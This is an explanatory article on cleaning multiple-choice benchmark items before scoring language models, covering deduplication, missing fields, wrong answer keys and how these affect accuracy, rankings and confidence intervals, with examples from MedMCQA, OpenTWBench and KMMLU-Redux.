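# Cleaning benchmark items before evaluation: duplicates, missing fields, option counts and their effect on measured model accuracy

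## Test items, accuracy scores and the steps of cleaning

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of test questions with recorded answers and a scoring rule. Developers use benchmarks to compare models, and readers use the results to judge what a model knows or can do. The questions come from old examinations, textbooks, websites or another model, and many have defects. Some questions appear more than once, some lack an answer option, and some refer to a diagram missing from the text file. Item cleaning means deleting or repairing such questions before scoring.

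Cleaning is easiest to follow on multiple-choice tests, because each part of a question is in its own field, where a program can check it. The format is also common. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 40.0% used multiple choice for at least some of their questions.

### An item as a data record

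An item is one test question with everything needed to score it. The table below shows an item from MedMCQA, a collection of questions in the style of India's postgraduate medical entrance examinations. The item is taken from openlifescienceai's *Dataset Card for MedMCQA*, the page that documents the downloadable data, and the question is shortened here.

| Part of the item | Field in the file | Content |
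|---|---|---|
| Stem (the question without its options) | question | A man of 40 has a cough, fever and a lung abscess, and his white-cell count is extremely high. Which term describes the blood findings? |
| Options | opa, opb, opc, opd | Leukemoid reaction; leukopenia; myeloid metaplasia; neutrophilia |
| Answer key (the option recorded as correct) | cop | 1 |
| Subject | subject_name | Pathology |
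| Source | no field of its own | An identifier only |

The three options intended as wrong answers are the distractors. The key is the field most worth checking, because the card numbers the options in two ways. Its field list describes the key as a number from 1 to 4, so the 1 in this record means the first option, leukemoid reaction. The explanation stored with the item supports that answer. But the card's technical schema numbers the options from 0 to 3, which would make 1 mean leukopenia, a shortage of white cells, when the patient has far too many. A scoring program that followed the schema would mark the wrong answer as correct. A completeness check would still pass the item, because every field is present and it has four options.

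Other benchmarks store more information with each item. MMLU Pro, a test with ten options per question, records the answer key both as a letter and as a position in the option list, so a program can check that the two match. It also has fields for the subject and source. OpenTWBench, a suite built from Taiwan's national examinations, stores the examination paper's identifier and the question number with each item, so anyone who suspects a wrong key can check the original PDF. MedMCQA indicates the source only through the part of the dataset an item belongs to. The training questions come from mock tests, the test questions from past papers of one real examination, and the development questions from past papers of another.

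### What accuracy counts

Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's answer matches the key:

accuracy = (number of items where the answer equals the key) ÷ (number of items)

Every item counts equally toward accuracy, whatever its quality. On a test of 1,000 items, 30 broken ones account for three percentage points of the score, more than the gap between many neighbouring models on a leaderboard. Scoring compares answers with the answer key, so a model that answers correctly loses the point when the key is wrong.

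The formula also works only if a program can tell which answer the model gave. Exact matching is the usual method; Bean and colleagues found it in 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed, alone or with other metrics. In a test that Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, a model scored 20.8% on one civics subject when the program searched its free text for an option letter, and 93.9% on the same questions when the prompt told it to put its letter in a marked box. To measure how cleaning affects a score, evaluators therefore have to keep the prompt and the answer-reading program fixed, because a change of format can hide the effect of deleting a few hundred items.

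### Validity, and what threatens it

Validity is the degree to which a score supports the claim someone makes from it. The idea comes from educational and psychological testing. NCME's *Testing Standards* describes the guidance that the National Council on Measurement in Education and two other American associations have published together since 1966. A test has no validity in itself. The same MedMCQA score might be decent evidence that one model recalls more textbook medicine than another but poor evidence that either could safely treat a patient. Cleaning can strengthen the first claim but does very little for the second, because the remaining items are still examination questions. Just over half of the papers in the review by Bean and colleagues (53.4%) offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what its authors said it did.

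Cleaning addresses four threats.

If one question appears six times in a test, a model that can answer it gets six points for one piece of knowledge. A model can also score from memory when a test question also appears in its training data.

An item is unanswerable if its stem refers to a missing X-ray, or to "the patient above" when the text above is gone. Models have to guess, so a strong model and a weak one do about equally well on it, which narrows the gap between their scores.

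*Unequal chances of guessing right.* A model that picks at random scores 25% on average when questions have four options and 10% when they have ten. Guessing also works better when the correct answer tends to appear in the same position. When Huang and colleagues had a model draft questions about everyday life in Taiwan, it put the correct answer in position A 84% of the time, so a model that always answered A would have scored 84%. After the team rearranged the options, the same strategy scored 24.9%.

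When an item's answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and one that makes the same error as the key is marked right. Wrong keys are also harder to find than the other defects because the record can look perfect.

A score can mislead because it reflects things unrelated to the subject, such as a lost diagram, or because the test leaves out part of the subject. Cleaning a test by deleting items reduces the first problem but can easily make the second worse. If every question with an image is removed from a radiology exam, the remaining questions may be flawless, but they no longer cover reading an image, which is most of what a radiologist does.

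### Structural filters and content audits

Cleaning can mean structural filtering or content auditing. A structural filter is a rule that a program applies to an item's fields or text without judging whether the answer is right. Examples include deleting any item that does not have exactly four options and deleting any item whose stem is under ten characters. A content audit checks whether a person with the right knowledge could answer the item and whether the key is correct. People, models or statistical methods can carry it out.

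A content audit can be automated. *MMLU-CF*, discussed below, uses language models to judge whether questions are factually sound, and no human reads the items. *LG-Bench* (2026), a life-sciences benchmark, used automated review followed by human review. An automated stage built around a committee of several models cut its 13,250 generated questions to 10,597. Human experts then checked 4,153 questions, including ones the committee had flagged and a random sample of the rest, and removed 397, which left 10,200.

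After the automated stage, the experts rejected nearly one in ten of the questions they read. That rate doesn't generalize to the whole set, because the questions they read included those already under suspicion. Roughly 6,400 of the 10,200 questions that were kept had no expert review. A structural filter can check every item with little effort, but it misses mistakes in well-formed items. An expert audit can catch those mistakes, but few builders have the resources to audit a whole benchmark. Bean and colleagues nonetheless recommend that builders verify the quality and relevance of every item, especially in large or machine-generated sets.

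### The usual rules, in order

Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2022), in *MedMCQA*, gave an early and fairly complete statement of the rules that later builders still use. Their stated aim was that a reader could answer every question from the text alone. They took these steps:

1. They excluded questions that did not have exactly four options.
2. They dropped questions with no best answer, and questions with missing or null options.
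3. They removed questions that depended on outside material, meaning images or tables.
4. They removed questions containing any word on a hand-made list, among them "equation", "graph", "map" and "India".
5. They repaired what they could: stray HTML tags, odd symbols, extra spaces, spelling and grammar.
6. They removed duplicates.

Most of these steps are structural filters, but requiring a best answer takes some judgement unless the source marks the question as having none. The word list is the least precise of the six steps. "Graph" and "map" are reasonable signs of a missing picture, but a question on India's vaccination schedule can be answered without one, and banning the country's name from a benchmark drawn from Indian examinations must remove some legitimate questions. It is hard to say how many, because the description gives a final size of 193,155 questions but no figure for any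 single rule.

*MMLU-CF* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents a replacement for MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a widely used test of 57 subjects whose questions have been public for so long that models may have memorised them. The team at Microsoft Research extracted 2.7 million multiple-choice questions from web pages on more than 3,000 domains and cleaned them by rule. They removed questions without exactly four options, then those with empty options, then those whose options were not labelled A to D. They capitalised all labels and adjusted the answer keys to match. Next, they removed questions shorter than ten characters, standardised the answer formats, stripped old question numbers, and checked that each key matched one of the item's options. Finally, they removed questions that began with a lowercase letter (often a sign of a sentence cut in half) or contained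 non-English characters, and deleted duplicates.

That left 1.66 million questions, a loss of about 38%. All the removed questions had failed structural rules, and nobody had yet checked whether any of the answer keys were correct.

The later steps removed far more questions. Zhao and colleagues sampled 50,000 of the 1.66 million questions, using difficulty ratings from GPT-4o and aiming for a harder mix than MMLU's. In the content audit that followed, three models (GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude) rated each question from 1 to 5 on criteria such as clarity, factual accuracy and whether the options overlapped, and the team kept questions that averaged above 4. The finished benchmark has 20,000 questions, half of them secret. The cut from 1.66 million to 50,000 was mostly about difficulty and balance, not defects, so a reader who sees only "2.7 million in, 20,000 out" will think the original questions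 were much worse than they were.

GPT-4o scored 88.0% on MMLU and 73.4% on the *MMLU-CF* test set. The gap of almost 15 points does not isolate the effect of cleaning, because the *MMLU-CF* team used different questions, selected them to be harder, reworded them and altered some of the options.

### A complete account: OpenTWBench

Few benchmark builders publish a count for every cleaning rule. Huang and colleagues do so for the part of their suite that draws on fifteen years of Taiwan's national examinations, in fields ranging from medicine and law to ship navigation. The exam papers and official answer keys come from the Ministry of Examination, which releases them as PDF files.

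The team could parse 11,621 of the 13,812 test papers, so some material was lost before any items were counted. They rejected a whole paper when the number of questions their program found differed from the number printed on it, because they considered a partly misread paper worse than none. The official answer keys are visual grids. If the program slips by one cell, every question receives its neighbour's answer, and the resulting items look normal. The team caught this error by checking individual questions against what they knew of the subject.

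The 11,621 papers gave 629,343 raw items. The table shows what happened to these items at each cleaning step, and the last column lists the threat described above that each removal addresses.

| Stage or reason for removal | Items | Share of raw items | Threat addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw items | 629,343 | 100% | |
| Reprint of an earlier item | 265,736 | 42.2% | Repetition |
| In English | 70,386 | 11.2% | None (scope) |
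| Not four options | 14,779 | 2.3% | Guessing chances |
| Depends on a figure | 6,113 | 1.0% | Unanswerable |
| Officially voided | 5,430 | 0.9% | Wrong key or faulty question |
| More than one answer to select | 3,513 | 0.6% | Guessing chances |
| Already in TMMLU+, an older benchmark | 2,948 | 0.5% | Repetition |
| Continues a previous item | 2,876 | 0.5% | Unanswerable |
| Correct option much longer than the others | 1,198 | 0.2% | Guessing chances |
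| Two identical options | 326 | under 0.1% | Guessing chances |
| Stem too short | 132 | under 0.1% | Unanswerable |
| Official keys conflict between years | 27 | under 0.1% | Wrong key |
| No question text | 25 | under 0.1% | Unanswerable |
| **Published** | **255,854** | **40.7%** | |
| Depends on missing material, found in a second pass | 2,180 | 0.3% | Unanswerable |
| **Scored** | **253,674** | **40.3%** | |

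The rows add up exactly. Cleaning removed 59% of the raw items, mostly reprints and questions in English. Reprints make up 42% of the raw items, and they can be good questions that the examiners used again. The questions in English are not defective either, but they fall outside a suite meant to test knowledge in Traditional Chinese. The other rules removed 37,367 items before publication, about 6% of the raw total. The four-option rule accounts for the largest share of these, at 2.3% of the raw items.

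Removing voided questions combines structural cleaning with content auditing. A program can find these items by a mark in the official key, which shows that the examination authority reviewed the question and withdrew it. The authority has therefore already done this part of the content auditing for exam-based benchmarks. Benchmarks scraped from the web usually have no equivalent review.

The team published 255,854 items but scored only 253,674, because the first figure filter missed questions that depend on a picture but don't say so in the expected words. The team found these in a reviewed pass over all 148 subjects after the first release. They left the published files unchanged, released a list of the 2,180 withdrawn items, and calculated every score on the rest. Anyone who downloads the dataset and ignores the list will run a slightly different test from the one in the paper.

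### Why the order of the steps matters

An item can break more than one rule, and a pipeline that deletes it at the first failure counts the deletion only under that rule. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) gives figures for such an overlap across 43 benchmarks, with 386,324 items in all, for models that read images as well as text. One filter removes items that every tested model gets right, and another removes items that models can mostly answer without seeing the image. Together they remove 115,916 items, of which 11,247 fail both filters. If the filters ran one after the other, the second would appear to remove 11,247 fewer items than it would alone, nearly a tenth of all removals. Reversing the order would change each filter's count but not the total.

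Reprints make the effect larger. Suppose a question with five options appeared in six examination papers. A builder who folds reprints first records five reprints and one item with the wrong number of options, while one who counts options first records six items with the wrong number of options and no reprints. The rows in the OpenTWBench table are sorted by size, so readers cannot tell from it which rule ran first. The 2.3% for items without four options therefore describes that row fairly but is not a reliable estimate of the share of raw items that lacked four options. The true share could be higher if reprints were folded first.

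The row for conflicting keys in the same table holds 27 items, and Huang and colleagues examined each one. In 14 of them, the keys differed because the questions referred to different pictures, such as two heart traces printed under the same stem in different years. Those items could equally be counted under missing figures. Another nine were flagged only because of differences in spacing or punctuation. Only two were questions whose official keys disagreed, so counting all 27 as proven key conflicts would overstate the number more than tenfold.

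The order of the cleaning steps can also change which questions survive. Filters that check one item at a time give the same final set in any order, because an item that fails any of them is removed. Removing duplicates is different, because whether one copy is kept depends on the others. If a builder keeps only the earliest copy of a question and a later filter removes that copy for garbled options, the question is lost even if a clean copy existed. Filtering first would have kept the clean copy. Repairs matter too, because "12. Which vitamin..." and "7. Which vitamin..." become identical only after the builder strips the numbers. This is a good reason to remove duplicates last, as Zhao and colleagues did.

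A benchmark builder can run every filter on the full raw set so that the counts don't depend on the order of the filters. The builder can then report how many items fail each rule, how many fail only that rule, and how many fail at least one rule.

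## How removing items changes an accuracy score

Accuracy on a whole test is a weighted average of accuracy on its parts, so simple arithmetic gives the effect of deleting one part. Suppose a builder removes a share d of the items. Let K be a model's accuracy on the kept items and R its accuracy on the removed ones. Then:

accuracy before = (1 − d) × K + d × R

accuracy after = K

change in accuracy = K − [(1 − d) × K + d × R] = d × (K − R)

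If the builder removes 5% of a test's items, and a model gets 80% of the kept items and 40% of the removed items right, the model's score rises from 78% to 80%. This two-point rise equals the fraction of items removed times the accuracy gap between kept and removed items (0.05 × 40).

Removing a small share of items cannot change a score much. A model's accuracy on the kept items and on the removed items can differ by at most 100 percentage points, so the change in its score can never exceed the share of items removed. The OpenTWBench team withdrew 2,180 of its 255,854 published items, or 0.85%, so no model's score could change by more than 0.85 points. A model that scored 20 points lower on the withdrawn items than on the rest would gain only 0.17 points.

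Removing items raises a model's accuracy score if the model was less accurate on them than on the remaining items, and lowers it if the model was more accurate on them. Removing a random half of the items would, on average, leave the score unchanged.

A builder can also repair items instead of deleting them. The score then changes by d × (R′ − R), where R′ is the model's accuracy on the repaired items. Repair and deletion give the same score only when the model is equally accurate on the repaired items and the other items.

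### Defects that raise scores and defects that lower them

Most defects make an item harder to answer, but some give the answer away. In *From KMMLU-REDUX to PRO*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for both kinds and counted four types of error in KMMLU, a Korean test of about 35,000 multiple-choice questions from websites where people post old exam papers.

| Error type | Example | Items | Share of test | Effect on scores |
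|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill-posed question | The stem refers to a passage that is missing | 512 | 1.46% | Lowers |
| Leaked answer | A note in the stem gives the answer | 42 | 0.11% | Raises |
| Notation error | x²⁰¹⁷ appears as x2017 | 846 | 2.42% | Lowers |
| Poor clarity | Stray spaces break up words | 1,284 | 3.67% | Lowers |

The leaked-answer example is a question about a drainage channel. Its stem includes a note from the website that the question is under repair, along with a request for readers to supply the options and the number of the correct answer, 3. Nobody could work out the answer from what remains of the options, but a model can be marked correct by copying the number.

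Hong and colleagues compared accuracy on flawed and sound items, and found that leaked answers inflated the models' scores while the other three types of flaw depressed them. The two effects on the total score differ greatly in size. Deleting the 42 items with leaked answers from a test of 35,000 cannot lower a score by more than about a tenth of a point. The other three types make up 7.55% of the test, so a model that scored 60% on sound items and 45% on these would gain about 1.1 points if they were deleted.

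The overall error rate of 7.66% doesn't include wrong answer keys. Hong and colleagues used text-matching rules to find leaked answers and GPT-4o to find the other defects, but they asked GPT-4o only about missing material, notation and grammar, not whether the key was right. The comparison also can't prove that the defects lowered accuracy, because notation errors occur in mathematics and chemistry questions, which may be harder for models anyway. The deletion formula applies either way, because removing the items changes the score by the same amount whatever caused the wrong answers.

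The cleaned test, KMMLU-Redux, has 2,587 items, and models score lower on it than on the original. Hong and colleagues removed easy items as well as flawed ones. They kept only exams for technical qualifications that require a degree or at least nine years' experience. They then dropped every question that at least four of seven small models answered correctly, which removed 38.6% of the items. If a larger model scored 90% on those questions and 60% on the rest, removing them would lower its score by 11.6 points, far more than removing a few flawed items could raise it.

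The filter lowered the small models' scores the most. Llama 3.2 3B, whose correct answers had been used to help choose which questions to delete, scored 17.59% on the finished test, well below the 25% expected from random guessing on four options.

The models ranked in almost the same order on KMMLU and KMMLU-Redux, with a rank correlation of 0.995, where 1 would mean an identical order. If every model's score drops by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change. But when the models differ widely in accuracy, the correlation can stay close to 1 even if a few models with similar scores swap places.

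### When cleaning reverses a ranking

Two models with close scores can swap ranks when cleaning changes their scores by different amounts. In this invented example, a test has 1,000 items, and 6% of them have wrong answer keys.

| Items | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 940 items with correct keys | 95% | 94% |
| 60 items with wrong keys | 5% | 40% |
| All 1,000 items, before cleaning | 89.6% | 90.8% |
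| After deleting the 60 items | 95% | 94% |

Model B learned the published errors, perhaps from a copy of the test in its training data, so it leads by 1.2 points before cleaning even though Model A gives more right answers. Deleting the 60 items raises A's score by 5.4 points and B's by 3.2, which puts A ahead.

Let s be A's lead on the sound items and r be B's lead on the wrong-key items. Model B is ahead on the uncleaned test, and cleaning reverses the ranking, when:

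d × r > (1 − d) × s, or equivalently d > s ÷ (s + r)

Here s is 1 point and r is 35 points, so the threshold is 1 ÷ 36, or 2.8%. If 27 of the 1,000 items had wrong keys, A would lead both before and after their removal. If 28 did, removing them would reverse the ranking. If A led by 5 points on the sound items, the threshold would rise to 12.5%.

Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B is close to a real example of Model B. It is a reward model, a type that developers train to score the quality of other models' answers. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) used the answers of 114 models, including six reward models, to detect items that were probably mislabelled. Skywork's answers matched 78% of the detected wrong labels, against 38% for its peers. With that 40-point gap, a rival's one-point lead on sound items would disappear once 2.4% of the labels were wrong.

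Land and Bikel could not tell whether the model had accidentally trained on benchmark material or its developers had tuned it too closely to the benchmarks. They found the gap only on tests where the model picks the best of several responses. On factual multiple-choice questions, reward models matched wrong answer keys no more often than other models did. The case is therefore good evidence that a model can learn a benchmark's errors, but weaker evidence that this distorts rankings on knowledge tests.

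Large changes in how models rank on mislabelled items often leave the overall ranking intact. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) compared 34 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. On the images whose labels they could correct, NASNet-large ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a much smaller model, went from last to first. Because these images made up only 2.9% of the test, the ranking on the full test was largely unchanged.

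Northcutt and colleagues then simulated noisier tests by randomly dropping correctly labelled images. ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels once 9% of the test images were mislabelled. Their method probably exaggerates the swing. It used ResNet-50's predictions to flag suspect images, and it counted an image as correctable when human reviewers agreed with the label it proposed. The corrected labels therefore favour models whose predictions resemble ResNet-50's.

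### The ceiling set by wrong keys

If a share w of the answer keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 1 − w, which is 94% in the example above. A model can score higher only by matching some of the wrong keys. On such a test, a rise from 94% to 96% means the model reproduces more of the benchmark's mistakes.

Wrong answer keys lower the scores of strong models more than those of weak ones. A model that guesses at random matches a wrong key as often as a right one, so its average score stays the same. The next table shows the effect of 6% wrong keys on models that never match a wrong key.

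| Accuracy on sound items | Reported score | Share of lost points due to wrong keys |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56.4% | 14% |
| 80% | 75.2% | 24% |
| 90% | 84.6% | 39% |
| 98% | 92.1% | 76% |
| 100% | 94.0% | 100% |

The weakest model in the table loses most of its points on things it doesn't know. For a model at 98%, three quarters of the lost points come from wrong answer keys, so someone who reads through its "errors" to find its weaknesses will mostly find flaws in the benchmark.

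*KAIO* (2025), which introduces a set of harder Korean questions, places the threshold at around 80% accuracy, above which the remaining errors often come from ambiguous or mislabelled items. The threshold varies between tests because it depends on the share of answer keys that are wrong, w. If a model's answers never match the wrong keys, those keys account for half of its lost points when it scores 1 − 2w. That score is 80% if 10% of the keys are wrong and 98% if 1% are wrong.

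Audits of strong models' failures are consistent with this arithmetic. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists check questions that GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, had failed on every attempt. On UGPhysics, a benchmark of undergraduate problems, the physicists attributed 18 of 22 failures to a faulty question or reference answer, three to the grading program and one to the model. Across UGPhysics and two other benchmarks built from public material, only four of 152 failures were the model's fault, and scores rose after correction. On the other two benchmarks, however, most failures came from grading programs that rejected correct formulas written in a different form, which cleaning the items does not fix.

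The share of errors due to bad items also varies widely between benchmarks. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports a manual check of frontier models' errors on a range of simpler tests. Bad labels or questions caused most of the errors on most of the tests, but the share ranged from 0% to 93%. A high score alone therefore doesn't prove that the remaining errors are due to bad labels or questions.

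Builders can estimate the ceiling on accuracy by checking a sample of labels. *TamilEOT* (2026), which tests whether a model can tell when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished a turn, put its label accuracy at 97.1%. Its best model scored 86.13%, about 11 points lower, so label quality was not yet what limited the model. The estimate is rough because it comes from one listener's judgments of 197 clips. OpenTWBench put the noise in the answer keys for Taiwan's national examinations at about one in a thousand. It warns against interpreting score differences smaller than that between models, particularly on small subsets.

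### What a smaller test costs in precision

Deleting items also leaves fewer answers to average. The questions in a test are a sample of those its builder could have asked, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for items marked right or wrong, where p is accuracy and n the number of items:

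standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. A model that scores 90% on 1,000 items has a standard error of 0.95 points and an interval of about ±1.9 points. If the builder deletes 60 items and the score stays at 90%, the standard error rises to 0.98 points, and the interval is still about ±1.9.

At a given accuracy, deleting a share d of the items widens the confidence interval by a factor of 1 ÷ √(1 − d). Deleting 6% of the items makes it 3% wider, and deleting half makes it 41% wider. Going from about 35,000 items in KMMLU to 2,587 in KMMLU-Redux makes it 3.7 times as wide. For a model with 75% accuracy, the interval grows from about ±0.5 to ±1.7 percentage points. Removing only the 7.66% of items with errors would have widened it by about 4%, so nearly all the lost precision came from choosing harder exams and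 dropping easy questions.

The standard error does not include the effect of wrong answer keys. A test with 100,000 items and 6% wrong keys gives a very narrow interval around a score that may be six points too low. Adding items with the same share of wrong keys would narrow the interval further without correcting the score. Deleting the items with wrong keys removes this error and widens the interval slightly.

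The formula assumes that items are independent, so it understates the uncertainty when questions repeat. It also needs a reasonably large test. Bowyer and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that intervals of this kind are unreliable below a few hundred items, and recommend Bayesian intervals or frequentist methods better suited to small samples. Expert audits can easily leave a test that small. For example, the six corrected physics sets that Ansari and colleagues used have 49 to 116 questions each.

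When two models answer the same items, a paired comparison gives a smaller error for the difference between them, because both tend to find the same questions hard. The formula uses each model's standard error and the correlation between their item scores:

standard error of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation)

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparison as a general practice because it adds precision without new data. Even so, Miller calculates that under plausible assumptions a test needs about 1,000 independent questions to detect a three-point difference 80% of the time.

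The gaps in the ranking example are smaller than that. With a correlation of 0.5, Model B's 1.2-point lead before cleaning has a standard error of 0.9 points, and Model A's one-point lead afterwards has a standard error of 0.7 points. Neither lead is statistically significant at the 95% level. The test would need roughly 2,500 items, with the same proportions throughout, for both leads to be significant.

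*New Report*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, or performance on the wider universe of similar questions. If Model A gives the same answers on every run, its lead on the 940 sound items holds for those items, but an evaluator needs the larger test to claim that A would also lead on new questions of the same kind.

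## Duplicate questions: how they are found and what they do to a score

The usual standard error formula assumes that each item is independent evidence about a model. Duplicates break that assumption, and tests built from old examinations can contain many. For *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025) collected 9,978 multiple-choice questions from 192 Chilean teacher examinations held between 2017 and 2023. In many exam years, more than 30% of the questions also appeared in another year, and in 2020 most did.

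Copies of a question often differ slightly. Examiners reorder the options or fix a typo, a PDF reader breaks a line in a different place, and a website publishes a reworded stem. A benchmark builder has to decide how much two items can differ and still count as the same question.

### Matching methods and their errors

| Method | Two items match when | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | Their texts are identical after normalisation | Misses a copy with one changed word |
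| Fingerprint of stem and sorted options | They have the same stem and the same options, in any order | Misses a copy with one new distractor |
| Edit distance | A few single-character changes turn one text into the other | Merges questions that differ in one decisive word |
| SimHash or MinHash | They share most of their short character sequences | Misses paraphrases |
| Embedding similarity | A language model represents them by similar lists of numbers | Merges different questions on the same topic |

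A hash is a short code computed from a text. Identical texts always produce the same code, so a program can find copies among millions of items without comparing every pair. Benchmark builders normalise the text before hashing it to remove differences that don't matter. For *Cookie-Bench*, a test of how well models build web pages from written requests, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) converted every request to lower case, collapsed repeated spaces and stripped punctuation from both ends.

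Too much normalisation creates false matches. Converting text to lower case turns both Co (cobalt) and CO (carbon monoxide) into "co", and one common Unicode setting turns 10² into 102. Huang and colleagues avoided that setting when they extracted Taiwan's examination papers, because it would have erased distinctions the papers rely on.

For multiple-choice items, the hash should also ignore the order of the options. Huang and colleagues built a fingerprint from the stem and the sorted option texts, so a reprint with shuffled options still matched the original. They found 31,312 duplicate groups this way. The fingerprint leaves out images, so two questions with the same stem and options match even if one showed a normal heart trace and the other an abnormal one.

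Edit distance can match questions whose wording differs slightly. The most common version, Levenshtein distance, counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Programs usually convert this count to a ratio, where 100 means the texts are identical. Lelièvre and colleagues treated two questions as duplicates if the ratio was above 90 for either the stem alone or the whole question with its options. They allowed for small differences because GPT-4o-mini had translated each question from Spanish separately, so two copies of the same question could differ slightly in English.

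Two questions can have a high similarity ratio but opposite answers. "Which of these drugs raises blood pressure in healthy adults?" has 61 characters, and changing "raises" to "lowers" substitutes five of them. The other 56 are unchanged, which gives a ratio of about 92 out of 100, so a threshold of 90 would merge the two questions.

Edit distance is also slow, because the program has to compare every pair of items. The Chilean pool has about 50 million pairs, which is manageable, but a pool of 1.66 million questions has 1.4 trillion. SimHash and MinHash are practical for large pools. SimHash breaks a text into short overlapping character sequences and combines them into a string of bits, so similar texts produce strings that differ in only a few bits. MinHash estimates the share of such sequences that two texts have in common.

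Yang and colleagues used SimHash with two-character sequences and a default threshold of three differing bits. They then compared the requests again, giving more weight to rare character sequences, and merged those whose similarity exceeded 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. Exact matching and SimHash cut 1,000 requests to 965, and the weighted comparison removed only one more. Perhaps few paraphrases were left, but both steps may also have missed some, because requests that use different words share few character sequences.

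Embeddings are better for finding paraphrases. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text's meaning. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) had models write questions from textbook chapters. The researchers embedded each stem together with the text of its correct answer, and discarded any question with a similarity above 0.90 to one they had already kept. This removed 151 of about 2,000 accepted questions, including 13% of those on corporate finance and 3% of those on machine learning.

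Some of the 151 were probably different exercises on the same idea. Two bond-pricing questions with different interest rates have nearly the same embedding but different answers. Islam and colleagues wanted to avoid such pairs anyway. Their instructions to the question-writing model defined a duplicate as any question that tests the same concept or follows the same reasoning as an earlier one, even with new numbers and a new story.

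The filter compared only questions from the same chapter. The machine-learning questions came from three textbooks, so versions of the same exercise from two books could both remain. Experts who reviewed the finished tests reported no duplicates, but this is weak evidence because they read only a random tenth of the questions, plus some that strong models had failed. A random tenth contains both members of a given pair only about 1% of the time.

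The number of extra duplicates a tolerant method finds depends on where the copies came from. In *AGENTS-AS-PEERS*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models write 35 questions each and kept all 420. One author then read the set and found 346 distinct tasks. Only 22 of the 74 surplus questions were word-for-word copies, so exact matching would have missed the other 52.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, found the reverse in datasets of human ratings for image captions. They first searched for identical images and captions, then allowed near-identical ones. The looser rule raised the largest overlaps between datasets by less than one percentage point. Most copies were exact because the datasets drew on shared images and ratings, whereas the 12 models had written their questions independently.

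Thresholds from one project don't transfer to another, and 90 on an edit-distance scale is not equivalent to 0.90 on a cosine scale. For *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) needed test questions with no near-copies, so they set strict thresholds. Their filter removed 4,423 of MMLU's 14,042 test questions and 29,756 of 33,410 questions from Social IQa, a test of everyday social reasoning. They warn that these counts overstate the number of real duplicates because the filter had to be so strict. A benchmark builder who wants to keep good questions should read pairs just above and just below the threshold before deleting anything.

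### Answer letters and shared stems

After finding duplicates, a benchmark builder will want to know whether their answer keys agree, but comparing the recorded letters gives a badly wrong result. Huang and colleagues made this mistake with TMMLU+, the older benchmark drawn largely from the same Taiwanese examinations. Its 23,072 questions include 821 groups of duplicates, and the letters disagreed in 322 of those groups.

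Nearly all of these conflicts came from shuffled options. If "vitamin C" is option A in one copy and option D in another, the keys A and D refer to the same answer. When the team compared the answer texts, only one conflict remained, a chemistry question about counting polymers whose answer was 5 in one copy and 7 in the other. Comparing only the letters would have flagged 39% of the groups as having at least one wrong key. The answer texts also need to be normalised before they are compared, because a stray space can look like a conflict.

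Matching on the stem alone causes a different error. It treats separate questions as duplicates, because examiners reuse stock stems. In Taiwan's exam papers on mechanical ventilation, six different questions from 2014 to 2019 share a stem about which ventilation mode the figure shows, and they have three different answer keys. In the sample of 22,021 items that Huang and colleagues use to compare models, 247 separate items share 119 stems. A program that stored each result under its stem would overwrite 128 results.

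That is only 0.6% of the sample, but other tests may use stems such as "Which of the following statements is correct?" more often. The Chilean rule could wrongly merge such questions because it treats items with matching stems as duplicates even when all four options differ. Requiring the options to match too would prevent these false merges, but it would miss reprints with rewritten options.

### What copies reveal about the answer key

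Before deleting duplicates, a benchmark builder can use them to check the answer key. Taiwan's Ministry of Examination publishes an official key with each paper, so a reprinted question has several keys to compare. Huang and colleagues found that all the keys agreed in 31,285 of 31,312 groups of duplicates, or 99.91%. Only two of the other 27 groups had real conflicts. The agreement rate in TMMLU+ was similar, with one conflict in 821 groups.

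This check can catch errors by the extraction program as well as by the examiners. If the program had read one paper's answer grid one cell off, that paper's keys would have differed from those in other printings.

Agreement between copies doesn't prove that the keys are right. If each key had a small, independent chance e of being wrong, two copies would disagree about 2e of the time, and a disagreement rate of 0.09% would imply that fewer than one key in 2,000 is wrong. But examiners who reuse a question can easily reuse its key, and then both copies agree on the same mistake. The comparison also can't test questions that appeared only once. It is good evidence that the keys are consistent and that the program copied them correctly, but weaker evidence that an expert would accept every answer.

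### Choosing which copy to keep

Before choosing which copy to keep, a program has to group the matched pairs, and the grouping rule can change how many questions remain. Suppose question A resembles B, and B resembles C, but A and C fall below the threshold. Yang and colleagues put all connected questions in one group, so only one of the three remains. Islam and colleagues go through the questions in order and compare each one only with those already kept. They remove only B if A comes first, but both A and C if B comes first.

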